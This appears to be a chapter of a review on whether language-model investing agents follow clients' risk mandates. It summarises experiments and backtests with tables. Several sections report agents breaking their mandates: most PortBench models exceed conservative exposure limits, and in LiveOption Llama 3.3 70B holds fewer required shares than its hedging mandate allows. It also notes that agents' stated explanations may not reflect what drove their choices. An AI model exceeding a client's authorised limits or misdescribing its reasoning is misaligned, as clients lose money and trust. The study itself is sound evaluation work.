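Compared with the 100 people, the six models fell in a narrow range in the middle. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback pushes models towards an average attitude. Part of the difference is expected, because six models would usually span a narrower range than 100 people even if both came from the same distribution. But very cautious and very bold clients probably can't rely on finding a model whose default risk attitude suits them, so they need a mandate that changes how the model behaves.

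### Does ethical training make models cautious?

Training models to be harmless, helpful and honest might also change how much risk they take. Ouyang and colleagues first compared their models' risk-taking with an outside ranking of the models' safety. Safer models tended to be more cautious, but the ranking explained only about 9% of the differences in risk-taking.

They then trained Mistral 7B, a small 2023 model with few ethical safeguards, on short sets of questions with good answers. Three versions each learned from about 60 examples of a single quality (harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty), and a fourth learned from all 178 examples. On new questions, the share of acceptable answers rose from about half to over 94% for the quality each version had trained on.

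All four trained versions chose the label "risk-averse" in every run, but their portfolios were less uniform. The table shows the average share each version put into the index fund, first without an assigned attitude and then after being told to be a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent.

| Version | No attitude assigned | Risk-loving | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
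| Original | 58% | 72% | 43% | 36% |
| Harmless | 54% | 71% | 56% | 35% |
| Helpful | 69% | 87% | 72% | 45% |
| Honest | 63% | 73% | 66% | 43% |
| All three | 35% | 39% | 34% | 36% |

When the model was not assigned a risk attitude, training it on helpful or honest answers raised the share it put in stocks. Only the combined training lowered that share sharply. In the betting task, however, all four versions bet less than the original model.

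The combined version, in the bottom row, matters most for anyone writing a mandate. It held almost the same portfolio whatever risk attitude the prompt assigned, and in the betting task it bet nothing under all three instructions. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that ethical training creates a caution that instructions cannot easily override.

Another explanation is that the training damaged a small model. Its score on a test of recognising sentiment fell from 70% to 17%. When asked to choose among six gambles, it picked the second-safest every time, whatever attitude it was assigned. It may have lost some of its ability to follow instructions rather than become cautious. Ouyang and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones, so they can't tell whether the same amount of training on ethically neutral text would have had a similar effect.

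The researchers repeated the combined training on four other models and estimate that a 10% improvement in ethical answers reduces risk-taking by 2% to 8%, depending on the task. This estimate draws on thousands of answers but only five models. GPT-4o, which already gave good answers to more than 90% of the ethical questions, hardly changed in its ethics or its risk-taking. Mistral changed the most in its ethics and was among those that changed the most in risk-taking, so it strongly influences the estimate. The experiment shows that training unrelated to investing can change how much risk a model takes, but it is much weaker evidence that a commercial model is more cautious because its developer made it safer.

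The training also affected forecasts. Ouyang and colleagues gave the Mistral versions transcripts of large US companies' earnings calls and asked whether each company would raise its capital spending. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average forecast was 0.124 for the original and 0.001 for the combined version. Because "no information is provided" counted as zero, the combined version may have mostly given no forecast. Either way, asking such an agent to take more risk, as a correction for its caution, would not change its forecasts.

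### Assigning an attitude

Larger models respond when a prompt assigns them a risk attitude. Cho and colleagues repeated their questionnaire after changing the first line of the prompt, for example to "Suppose you are a risk-averse individual." The next table shows the average risk scores.

| Description in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual investor (default) | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
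| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.7 | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| In their 20s | 29.9 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| In their 50s | 19.9 | 21.1 | 15.2 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |
| No investing experience | 9.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Professional experience | 26.8 | 26.0 | 24.1 |

Each model's score rose by at least 24 points when the description changed from "risk-averse" to "risk-seeking", far more than scores differed between models given the same description. The wording of the mandate therefore mattered more than the choice of model, at least for these three.

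Facts about the client also strongly affected the scores when the prompt gave no other information. All three models gave an investor with no experience a lower score than one described as risk-averse. This is partly because the questionnaire includes questions about investment knowledge and past investments. But a beginner may be willing to take considerable risk, and a model that treats inexperience as caution would be inferring a preference the client never stated.

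The label also changed the models' answers about time horizon, which it did not specify. Gemini's time-horizon score fell from 18 by default to 10 for a risk-seeking investor, while GPT-4o's rose slightly. Gemini seems to have answered as if the investor were a short-term speculator. Schwab's method favors less aggressive portfolios for shorter horizons, so this assumption would partly offset the client's request. Stating the horizon separately in the mandate would make such an assumption less likely.

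In these tests, a more cautious answer is always a reasonable response to "risk-averse". *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) reports an auction experiment where caution is not a reasonable response. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B were tested separately in auctions where three bidders competed for a prize. Each bidder privately learned what the prize was worth to them, between $0 and $49. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid.

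Under these rules, the best bid is exactly what the prize is worth to the bidder. Suppose it is worth $30 and the highest rival bid is $28. A bid of $30 wins, costs $28 and earns $2. A bid of $25 loses and earns nothing. Bidding less never lowers the price the winner pays, but it can give up a profitable win. Bidding $30 can't lose money, because the winner never pays more than their bid. The best bid is therefore the same for cautious and bold bidders.

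Without a persona, the four models bid an average of $2.67 too little. When Zhu and colleagues told the models that they were risk-averse and would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10, the average shortfall grew to $4.71. A risk-seeking persona, which would pay $6 for the same toss, made Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $8.40 too much on average but affected the other models less. The risk-averse persona also caused more mistakes in a second task, ranking schools, where the best strategy is to give one's true order of preference. The share of school pairs in the wrong order rose from 4.2% to about 19%.

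Zhu and colleagues treat the persona results as exploratory. The risk-averse persona increased bidding errors in all four models, but the effect was not statistically significant in a stricter test that counted each model as one observation. A test with only four observations can detect very little. In a separate comparison, more capable models were close to the best strategy without help, so they may be less easily misled.

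The models probably do this because they associate "risk-averse" with smaller numbers and don't work out whether a smaller bid is safer. An investing agent could make a similar mistake. For example, it might refuse to buy options that insure against a market fall because options sound risky, even though these would reduce the client's possible losses.

The coin toss doesn't make the persona precise either, because its stakes, like those in Holt and Laury's lotteries, are too small to determine an investor's gamma. Paying $4 for the toss implies a gamma of about 0.24 if utility depends only on the payoff, but about 8,000 if it depends on total wealth of $100,000.

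### One thousand clients

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested whether models use a client's other characteristics as well as the stated risk tolerance. They wrote 1,000 synthetic client profiles that covered age, income, savings, debt, dependents, investment experience, time horizon, education, marital status and one of four levels of risk tolerance, from conservative to aggressive. Profiles could also include goals such as paying for education. The researchers used Latin hypercube sampling to spread the values evenly and keep the characteristics almost unrelated to each other. This let them separate the effects of age and savings on the advice, which is hard to do with real clients because older people tend to have larger savings.

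GPT-4o and three models from 2026 (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano) acted as financial advisers. They divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts and Treasury bonds to stock funds and cryptocurrency, and explained their choices.

Ross and Lo could not look inside the models, so for each of seven asset classes they fitted a simpler statistical model, called a surrogate, to predict the advice from the client's profile. A surrogate that predicts well shows which facts the advice depended on. The surrogate for GPT-4o's stock allocations explained 88% of the variation between clients, and risk tolerance accounted for 88% of its predictive weight.

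Ross and Lo measure how concentrated the advice is on a few facts by squaring each fact's share of the weight and adding up the squares. If a profile has five facts and each has a 20% share, the concentration is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. If risk tolerance has 80% and the other four have 5% each, it is 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65. If one fact determines everything, it is 1. The concentration for GPT-4o's stock allocations was 0.78. Almost all of that came from risk tolerance, which had an 88% share and so contributed 0.88², or about 0.77.

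| Model | Share of risk tolerance, stocks | Stocks, with web search | Share of risk tolerance, bonds | Bonds, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% | 39% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% | 52% | 43% |

Ross and Lo summarise the share as 57% to 88% across most models, but their detailed results for stocks and bonds fit that range only for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano. In the two larger GPT-5.4 models, risk tolerance was still the most important fact but had only about half the weight or less. For cash, GPT-5.4 relied most on how much money the client already had available, a sensible guide to how much more cash they need. Ross and Lo conclude that greater scale alone does not solve the problem, though their results suggest that the problem was smaller in the newer models.

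The newer models also recommended more similar portfolios to different clients. Ross and Lo measured how much the portfolios of every pair of clients overlapped. On average, two clients advised by GPT-4o had roughly 40% of their money in the same products, compared with just over half for two clients advised by GPT-5.4. A model can use more of a client's profile and still recommend similar portfolios if each fact changes the advice only a little.

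All four models tended to allocate in round numbers. Without web search, between 89% and 100% of their allocations were multiples of 5%. An agent that rounds this way can't follow a finely graded risk setting, because two clients with slightly different tolerances will often get the same portfolio.

### What web search changed

In a second version of the experiment, the models had to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions before giving advice. They rarely searched unless the prompt required it. They never searched when it was optional, and they searched for fewer than 1% of clients when the prompt encouraged it.

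Searching had its largest effect on GPT-4o's cash allocations, where risk tolerance's share fell from 82% to 42%. The changes for stocks and bonds were small and went in both directions. Ross and Lo write that the concentration of GPT-4o's stock allocations rose by 16%, but the largest share fell from 88% to 81%, which implies that concentration fell.

They interpret the lower concentration as a sign that the models drew on more facts about the client. However, the surrogates also became less accurate for most asset classes. If search results made the advice more random, risk tolerance would predict it less well even if the models paid no more attention to anything else. The portfolio results are also mixed. All four models produced more diversified portfolios, but those from the three GPT-5.4 models also became more alike, probably because every search returned similar market news.

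Search affected the models' explanations differently from their portfolios. Two other language models judged the explanations for a sample of 100 clients per model. They usually preferred the explanations GPT-5.4 wrote with search and those GPT-4o wrote without it. These preferences don't show whether the stated reasons determined the portfolio. In Zhu and colleagues' auctions, one helpful hint cut the average bidding error from $3.20 to $1.95, but none of the 600 written plans repeated the hint's point. A client who reads that an agent "considered your age and time horizon" can't tell from that statement whether either fact changed the portfolio.

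### Following the label too little or too closely

Ross and Lo call the reliance on a few facts "heuristic collapse" and consider the resulting advice unsuitable, since the law requires an adviser to take into account the client's whole situation. They report that Fieberg and colleagues found a similar reliance on stated risk tolerance in 32 models but judged it broadly appropriate.

Portfolio theory partly supports the second view. In Merton's formula, gamma is the only fact about the client that determines the share in stocks. An adviser who followed it exactly, with the same forecast for everyone, would score 1, the highest possible concentration. A high score is also appropriate when only one fact is relevant. In GPT-4o's advice on tax-advantaged accounts, the goal of paying for education carried 84% of the weight. Since the list of products included a college savings plan, this is largely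 what a good adviser would do.

However, the formula gives the wrong answer for Christy, who needs all her money for a purchase on a fixed date. If her profile is labeled "aggressive" and the purchase is two years away, a model that mostly follows the label will put too much of her money in stocks. The concentration score can't show how often this happens, because it averages over all clients, including many for whom the other facts hardly matter. A more direct test would keep the "aggressive" label and change only the purchase date. If the share in stocks stays the same as the date approaches, the agent is ignoring the client's capacity for loss.

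Cho and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-4o can respond to risk capacity. When the prompt did not mention risk tolerance, a description of below-average wealth nearly halved the model's risk score. Ross and Lo's profiles stated both capacity and tolerance, and tolerance dominated the same model's choice of stocks. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but stating a risk tolerance may lead a model to neglect facts that it would otherwise use.

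Strengthening the label is therefore a poor fix for an agent that seems to ignore its mandate. The Mistral version with combined training needed to respond more to its instruction, while GPT-4o probably needed to respond less to the word "aggressive" and more to the rest of the profile. A designer can describe capacity as concretely as tolerance, for example "the client needs $60,000 in March 2028", but should test whether the agent acts on that information.

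### What single answers cannot show

In nearly all of these experiments, the model makes one decision and then starts afresh. An agent that trades for months sees its own gains and losses, reads new information every day and may have a record of its earlier reasoning, any of which could change how it behaves under a mandate.

Even small inconsistencies add up when an agent makes repeated decisions. In Sun and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro chose its most common portfolio category 70% of the time. If it made a fresh choice every day with those odds, it would switch categories on at least 42% of days, and the client would pay for each trade even though neither the market nor the mandate had changed. Giving the agent a record of its current holdings might make it more consistent, but an experiment that clears its memory after every answer can't test this.

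A single question also doesn't expose the model to losses. A person who calls themselves aggressive may sell in the first crash, and a model's answer about a hypothetical crash is weak evidence of what it would do after weeks of reading bad news and its own worried notes. Whether the stakes are hypothetical may matter less for models than for people, since a model never owns the money. When Ouyang and colleagues multiplied the sums in the index-fund task by 100, the ranking of models from cautious to bold stayed almost the same.

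*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated decisions outside finance by having Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024, search for food in a simple game. At each step, the agent chose one of nine locations. Locations further out offered more food but a greater chance of a predator attack, which the agent had to learn from experience. Each agent had a short description of its attitude to risk and made 120 choices alone.

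| Persona | Average location, last 60 choices | Share of choices ending in an attack | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 3.1 | 15% | 7.7 |
| Risk-neutral | 4.5 | 27% | 12.1 |
| Risk-seeking | 7.2 | 58% | 14.7 |

Agents with different personas still behaved clearly differently after many choices, and the risk-seeking agents stayed far out even though more than half of their choices ended in an attack. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an agent to keep following its mandate. But the risk-seeking agents also earned the most on average, so the game didn't test whether they would keep taking risks if doing so lost them money overall.

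In a second phase, pairs of agents chose locations separately, and the game sent both to the midpoint. When Okada and colleagues paired a risk-averse agent with a risk-seeking one, their choices averaged 5.7, above the 5.1 midpoint between the two personas' usual locations. Across all pairs, the more cautious agent compromised more. In many proposed investment systems, several agents discuss each trade. If the same thing happens there, a client could end up with more risk than the cautious agent's instructions allow, even though each agent follows its own instructions when tested alone.

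## Backtests: agents given a mandate in words

A short description such as "risk-averse" can change a language model's answer to a single question. Managing a portfolio is harder, because the description has to affect how the agent judges many assets and divides money among them, often over many months. Three groups of researchers have backtested agents that received their mandate as text. Most agents adjusted their portfolios in the direction the mandate required, but usually by too little.

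### Picking stocks for a cautious client

*AlphaAgents* (Zhao, Garber and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the asset manager BlackRock, describes a stock-picking team of three GPT-4o agents. One read company accounts, one read news and analysts' ratings, and one studied prices and trading volumes. Each recommended buying or selling a stock, and if they disagreed, they debated until they agreed. The prompts described the client as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking.

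The team used information from January 2024 to select from 15 randomly chosen technology stocks, and weighted its selections equally. The portfolios ran for four months from 1 February 2024. The benchmark held all 15 stocks.

The risk-averse prompt affected which stocks were selected. In one example, the price agent recommended selling a volatile stock for a risk-averse client but buying it for a risk-neutral one. The risk-averse team chose only a handful of stocks, and its portfolio lagged behind the benchmark as technology shares rose.

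The researchers dropped the risk-seeking prompt because it produced almost the same output as the risk-neutral one. They see this as a limit on how well prompts can separate neighbouring profiles. But GPT-4o distinguished the two labels in Cho and colleagues' questionnaire, so the agents may have had no way to take more risk. The risk-neutral price agent already held the whole benchmark, and the equal weights prevented it from putting more money into the most volatile stocks.

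It is also unclear whether the cautious portfolios were safer. Zhao, Garber and colleagues write that holding less technology stock "effectively limited downside risk", but they also write that "all portfolios experience larger drawdowns" in the caption to their chart of the risk-averse portfolios. They give no drawdown figures that would settle the question.

Larger drawdowns are plausible, because a portfolio of a few stocks from one sector is poorly diversified. Suppose every stock has a volatility of 40% and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The volatility of n equal holdings is then

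40% × √(0.5 + 0.5/n),

which is 29% for 15 stocks and 32% for four. A cautious agent that picks four stocks would need to find ones with an average volatility of about 37% just to match the benchmark's risk. An agent can therefore reject risky stocks one at a time and still end up with a riskier portfolio.

### Ten models, three profiles

*PORTBENCH* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) is a much larger test in which agents set portfolio weights across several kinds of asset. It covers ten Chinese language models from 2026 and 98 investable assets: 43 stocks and stock funds, 10 cryptocurrencies, 15 bond investments, 16 commodities, 10 real-estate investments and 4 cash instruments.

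On each decision date, the model received 60 trading days of prices, the correlations between assets, economic indicators, any available news and its current holdings. It first rated the outlook for each asset, then labelled each one "buy", "hold" or "sell", and finally set the portfolio weights. Ordinary code carried out the trades, charging 0.15% of the amount traded, and calculated the portfolio's risk.

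The models made monthly decisions in 2024, when the market mostly rose, and weekly decisions in three periods of market stress. These were the sharp fall in Chinese shares (August 2015 to February 2016), the Covid crash (February to May 2020) and the 2022 decline (May to December). Each model went through all four periods under each of three profiles.

| Profile | Maximum in stocks and crypto | Maximum drawdown |
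|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 40% | 10% |
| Balanced | 65% | 20% |
| Aggressive | 90% | 35% |

The conservative profile also required at least 40% in bonds and cash, and the balanced profile at least 20%.

An agent could meet the conservative exposure limits and still break the drawdown limit. If it spread its 40% evenly over the stocks and cryptocurrencies, 7.5% of the portfolio would be in crypto. A 60% fall in crypto prices would then cost the client 4.5% of the portfolio, almost half the permitted drawdown, before any losses on stocks. The two exposure limits also leave up to 20% for commodities and real estate, which can also fall.

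### How far the portfolios moved

The next table shows each model's volatility in 2024 under the conservative, balanced and aggressive profiles, and how many of its 11 decisions met the exposure limits. The last column gives the model's largest drawdown in any stress period under the conservative profile.

| Model | Volatility in 2024 | Decisions within exposure limits | Worst conservative drawdown |
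|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.5%, 9.7%, 10.7% | 2, 9, 10 | 11.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.9%, 10.3%, 9.7% | 0, 6, 11 | 17.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.2%, 12.4%, 16.6% | 0, 5, 7 | 11.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 8.9%, 14.0%, 15.8% | 0, 0, 11 | 11.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 9.2%, 11.9%, 18.3% | 0, 4, 6 | 15.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.0%, 15.9%, 17.9% | 0, 0, 7 | 14.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 9.0%, 11.7%, 15.5% | 0, 1, 11 | 11.2% |
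| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 8.3%, 12.4%, 13.8% | 0, 5, 11 | 13.4% |
| Hunyuan3-Preview | 9.2%, 11.7%, 11.6% | 0, 1, 7 | 14.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 9.9%, 13.3%, 17.0% | 0, 0, 2 | 14.6% |

The risk profile clearly affected the portfolios. When Zhao, Chen and Su compared the same model on the same date in 2024, the share in stocks and crypto was on average 17.5 percentage points higher under the aggressive profile than under the conservative one, and it was higher in 103 of 110 comparisons. Average volatility rose from 9.7% under the conservative profile to 12.3% under the middle one and 14.7% under the aggressive one. For eight of the ten models, it rose at both steps.

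The change was small compared with the change in the mandate, which raises the cap on stocks and crypto by 50 points, from 40% for conservative agents to 90% for aggressive ones. An aggressive agent can reasonably stay below 90%, because that is a cap and not a target. But Charles Schwab's model portfolios are meant as targets, and their share of stocks also differs by 50 points between conservative and aggressive.

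The ten models broke their exposure limits most often under the conservative profile. In 2024, only 2 of their 110 decisions under that profile met the limits, both made by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Under the balanced profile, 31 of 110 decisions met the limits, and under the aggressive profile, 83 of 110 did.

A habit of spreading money evenly probably explains much of this. On average, the models' portfolios overlapped by about 70% with an equally weighted one. Equal weights over the 98 assets put 54% in stocks and crypto and only 19% in bonds and cash, because the list contains so many stocks. From there, a model must move at least 21% of the money into bonds and cash to satisfy a conservative client. If the list had included more bonds, models with the same habit would have appeared to follow that client's mandate more closely.

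The models could have built far less volatile portfolios from the assets they had. A conventional optimiser that minimised variance using the same assets produced a portfolio with a volatility of 1.3% in 2024.

No model kept its drawdown within the conservative limit of 10% in all three stress periods. Seven did in 2015–16, but only Qwen3.7-Max did in 2020 and only Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite did in 2022. An earlier version of the paper reported that four models had passed all three periods.

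Nine of the ten models stayed within the balanced drawdown limit, and all ten stayed within the aggressive one. This is weak evidence that the models followed their mandates, because the limit rises by 25 percentage points from conservative to aggressive, while the average drawdown rose by less than 5 points in each stress period. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which exceeded the balanced limit in 2020, had a drawdown of 22.2% under that profile and 14.4% under the aggressive one.

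GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded very differently to the mandates. GLM-5.1's volatility was 11.0% under the conservative mandate, 15.9% under the balanced one and 17.9% under the aggressive one, so an aggressive client would have borne 63% more risk than a conservative one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's volatility barely changed, at 9.9%, 10.3% and 9.7%. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro met the balanced exposure limits in 6 of 11 decisions and the aggressive limits in all 11, while GLM-5.1 met them in 0 and 7. Counting only breaches would therefore make DeepSeek-V4-Pro look more obedient, but a portfolio that never changes can satisfy loose limits without following any mandate.

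Some models also took more risk within each asset class. Zhao, Chen and Su calculated what would happen if each agent kept the same total in each class but divided it evenly among the same assets. Estimated volatility would have fallen by 14.4% under the aggressive profile but only 1.6% under the conservative one. Besides buying more stocks and crypto, aggressive agents therefore concentrated on riskier or more closely related assets within each class, which the 17.5-point figure doesn't capture.

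### Where the mandate may have been lost

These results have an important weakness as a test of the models. The client's profile appeared only in the prompts for the first two steps, rating the outlook and labelling the assets. In the third step, when the model divided the money, it received market statistics and its earlier labels but was not told that the client wanted at most 40% in stocks and crypto. The fault may therefore lie in the pipeline and not in the models.

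The profile did influence the labels. Zhao, Chen and Su compared them with a simple rule of buying assets that gained more than 2% over the past 60 trading days and selling those that lost more than 2%. In 2024, the models' labels matched the rule 40% of the time under the conservative profile and 51% under the aggressive one, with an increase for all ten models. This is probably because the models gave fewer "buy" labels to rising assets when the client was cautious.

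If so, the pipeline turned a preference into a forecast. "Hold" could mean that the asset had poor prospects or that it was too risky for this client, and the third step could not distinguish the two. Markowitz avoids this problem by separating beliefs from the choice of portfolio.

The labels also seem to have had little influence on the weights. In another test under the balanced profile, the researchers replaced each model's labels with those from the rule. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for the labels rose by 0.70, but the score for the weights the model then chose rose by only 0.02. The score for the weights fell in 39 of 110 cases in 2024. So a preference that reached the third step only through the labels would probably have had a weak effect on the portfolio.

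Repeating the backtest with the profile included in the third prompt would help separate the two explanations. If the models still exceeded 40%, the cause would be the models themselves. A designer can also avoid relying on the model, as in *OpenPM* (2026), where software turns a mandate's words into numerical limits and enforces them.

The models' training data may also cover the test periods, since all four ended before the models were released. A model trained on data about the 2020 crash could sell stocks in time under any profile. This could badly distort the measured profits, but it matters less for comparisons between profiles, because each model had the same training under every profile. Zhao, Chen and Su also tested six of the models in real time over 12 trading days in July 2026, but they used only the balanced profile, so that test can't show how the models respond to different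 mandates.

### Mandates to hedge or earn income

A mandate can describe a purpose instead of a level of risk. In *LiveOption*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents one of two such mandates, either to protect a holding of shares against losses or to earn extra income from it. They tested eight models, from Llama 3.3 70B (late 2024) to GPT-5.6 Terra (2026). Each agent managed a fixed holding in AMD, Google, Nvidia, Tesla or a technology-heavy index fund, and cash worth 20% of the shares. It could trade options once a week throughout 2025 but could not sell the shares directly.

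Under the hedging mandate, agents could buy put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so it insures the holding against a fall in price. Agents could buy puts alone or sell cheaper puts to cover part of the cost. Under the income mandate, they could sell call options on shares they owned. A call gives its owner the right to buy shares at a fixed price, so an agent that sells one earns a fee but gives up any gains above that price. Agents could also sell puts if they had enough cash to buy the shares.

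Averaged over the eight models, the hedging mandate reduced the largest drawdown by 4.2 percentage points and the return by 7.9 points compared with simply holding the shares. The income mandate reduced the drawdown by 1.1 points and the return by 4.5. The agents therefore bought more protection when asked to hedge. The lower returns are consistent with following the mandate, because all five holdings rose in 2025 and insurance usually costs money in a rising market.

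The amount of protection varied widely between models with the same mandate. GPT-5.6 Terra reduced the drawdown by 9.2 points and gave up 13.7 points of return. Gemini 3 Flash reduced it by 1.8 points and gave up 6.2. Qwen3-235B gave up 7.3 points of return and ended with a slightly larger drawdown than if it had bought no insurance. The instruction to hedge did not specify how much insurance to buy or how much to pay for it, so the client's result depended heavily on the model. A fixed rule for buying puts reduced drawdowns about twice as much as the average agent did, for roughly the same loss of return.

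All the options that agents traded under the hedging mandate were puts. This doesn't show that they understood the mandate, because the rules allowed no other options and software checked every order. The income mandate allowed both puts and calls, and the agents all used calls.

Luo and colleagues also tested the effect of withholding information from agents. In a separate task, three of the models traded options on the day those options expired. Removing the task's rules from the text the agents received raised their average maximum drawdown only from 4.4% to 4.5%, while removing the description of their current portfolio raised it to 12.4%. The written rules may have mattered little because software still checked the orders. The second result is easier to explain, since an agent can hardly control its risk if it doesn't know what it holds. Luo and colleagues conclude that hard limits on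 risk belong in the software that executes orders, because prompts alone can't prevent dangerous trades.

Llama 3.3 70B achieved the third-largest reduction in drawdown under the hedging mandate, 6.9 points, but it broke the mandate. For four of its five holdings, it owned fewer shares than required on between 58 and 246 of the 250 trading days, and at times it owned none. Shares it didn't own couldn't lose the client money, but the mandate required it to keep the shares and protect them. The records don't show why the shares were missing. They may have been sold when the agent's puts expired, which can happen if the share price is below the put's agreed price.

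These results come from one run for each combination of model, mandate and holding, and all the holdings were concentrated in US technology. The training data for two of the models, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.6 Terra, extended into 2026, so it may have included how markets performed in 2025.

### Scoring obedience separately from profit

Profit is a poor measure of whether an agent followed its mandate, because which risk profile performs better depends on the market. The next table shows the average results of the ten models in PortBench.

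| Period | Largest drawdown, conservative | Largest drawdown, aggressive | Sharpe ratio, aggressive minus conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 to February 2016 | 9.0% | 11.8% | −0.42 |
| February to May 2020 | 12.1% | 14.6% | +0.94 |
| May to December 2022 | 12.1% | 16.8% | −0.04 |
| 2024 | 7.1% | 11.8% | +0.21 |

Aggressive agents had larger drawdowns in every period, as their mandate would suggest. Their Sharpe ratios were higher in two periods, including 2020, and lower in the other two, including 2015–16. A researcher who tested only one period might therefore conclude that the aggressive mandate made the agents better or worse investors, depending on the period.

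Ranking agents by performance can favour those that don't follow their mandate. Among the conservative agents in 2024, only DeepSeek-V4-Flash ever met the exposure limits, and it had the lowest Sharpe ratio (−0.03). Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the highest (0.99) and never met them.

Another option is to score the agent with the client's own utility function. *MemTrial* (2026) gives each decision a mean-variance score, but high returns in a strong market can outweigh the penalty for risk. In 2024, GLM-5.1's conservative portfolio returned 11.8% with a volatility of 11.0%, and its aggressive portfolio returned 21.0% with a volatility of 17.9%. For a cautious client with a risk aversion (gamma) of 5, the scores are 8.8% and 13.0%. GLM-5.1 would therefore have scored higher for this client by ignoring the conservative mandate, but only because the market happened to rise.

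A test of obedience should therefore examine what the agent chose, before the results are known. The researcher can give an agent the same data and holdings several times, change only the mandate, and record the portfolio. If each mandate has an intended exposure to risky assets, a fitted line summarises the response:

chosen exposure = a + b × intended exposure + error.

An agent that follows its mandate has an a of 0, a b of 1 and small errors, while one that ignores its mandate has a b of 0. If the intended difference between conservative and aggressive is 50 points, as in Schwab's portfolios, the average response in PortBench corresponds to a b of 0.35. An agent that always holds 20 points more in stocks than intended has a b of 1, but its a of 20 points gives a conservative client too much risk.

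A backtest can measure how much the portfolio changes when the mandate is reworded but its meaning stays the same. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026), which presents a simulated financial market, includes a suitable design. It gives 100 agents the same market scenario and describes ten levels of risk, from "extremely cautious" to "extremely aggressive", in ten paraphrases each. If two paraphrases of one level lead to portfolios as different as those from neighbouring levels, the agent can't reliably follow a scale that fine. Another ten agents receive a number from 0.0 to 0.9 instead of a description, so that words can be compared with numbers.

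For comparison, the design also includes a formula that makes the decision without a language model. The formula maximises mean-variance utility, and its gamma falls from 5.0 at the most cautious level to 1.4 at the boldest. However, its return forecast for the same market signals also becomes ten times as large. Before any cap on position size, the position at the boldest level is therefore about 36 times as large as at the most cautious, and the change in gamma accounts for a factor of only 3.6. A formula meant to represent risk tolerance should use the same forecast at every level.

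A measure of compliance can also rank models in the wrong order. In the earlier version of their paper, Zhao, Chen and Su scored how well each portfolio met its profile's limits, and treated large differences between a model's three scores as a sign that it had adapted. But a model that always met the limits would get the same score for all three profiles. A model that always held 50% in stocks would break the conservative cap and meet the other two, so it would appear to adapt. On this measure, GLM-5.1 seemed to give every client nearly the same portfolio. The revised version avoids this mistake by comparing exposures directly.

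Counting breaches is still useful because a client may care about a limit for its own sake, but evaluations should also report the size of each breach. An equally weighted portfolio of PortBench's 98 assets has 19.4% in bonds and cash, which is less than one point below the balanced profile's minimum of 20% but more than 20 points below the conservative profile's minimum. Each counts as one breach, though a balanced client would hardly notice the first, while the second could make a conservative client lose far more than they agreed to.

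## Backtests: mandates enforced by code

A designer who doesn't trust a language model to follow its mandate can use ordinary code to enforce it. Someone translates the mandate into numerical limits once. The model then proposes a portfolio, and the code adjusts the proposal to fit the limits before any order goes out. The model can no longer break the limits by ignoring them, so the client's protection depends on whether the limits match what the client meant.

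### From words to limits

*OpenPM*, a test framework from August 2026, enforces mandates in code. Its agents manage $1 million in shares of S&P 500 companies and cannot borrow or sell short. The client can pick one of three preset words, each standing for fixed limits.

| Preset | Maximum per stock | Maximum number of stocks | Minimum cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5% | 30 | 10% |
| Balanced | 10% | 20 | none |
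| Aggressive | 25% | 10 | none |

The client can also use their own words, such as "a cautious retiree". A language model then fills in the same numerical fields and gives a confidence level for the translation. If confidence is low or the request contradicts itself, the software flags the request and uses the balanced preset. This happens before trading starts, so the model can't reinterpret the client's words from day to day.

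The default is questionable because a client who makes the contradictory request for stock-market returns without any losses would get a preset that allows 100% in shares. Asking the client again would be safer. These limits also have no field for a date or a sum of money, so Christy, who needs all her money for one purchase, could only choose a more cautious preset and remember to change it as the date approached.

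### From proposal to allowed portfolio

Software first narrows the index to at most 50 stocks that are easy to trade. Six language-model analysts score each stock, using evidence such as prices, news and company filings. Another model, the constructor, proposes portfolio weights based on the scores and the mandate. Code called the critic then corrects the proposal.

Suppose a mandate allows at most four stocks and at most 30% in each, and requires 25% in cash. Stock C trades so thinly that the software allows at most 24% in it, a limit the model isn't given. The table shows how each correction changes an invented proposal, in the order *OpenPM* lists them. Money from each cut goes into cash.

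| Step | A | B | C | D | E | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's proposal | 36% | 24% | 26% | 12% | 2% | 0% |
| Keep the four largest holdings | 36% | 24% | 26% | 12% | 0% | 2% |
| Cap each stock at 30% | 30% | 24% | 26% | 12% | 0% | 8% |
| Apply the liquidity limit to C | 30% | 24% | 24% | 12% | 0% | 10% |
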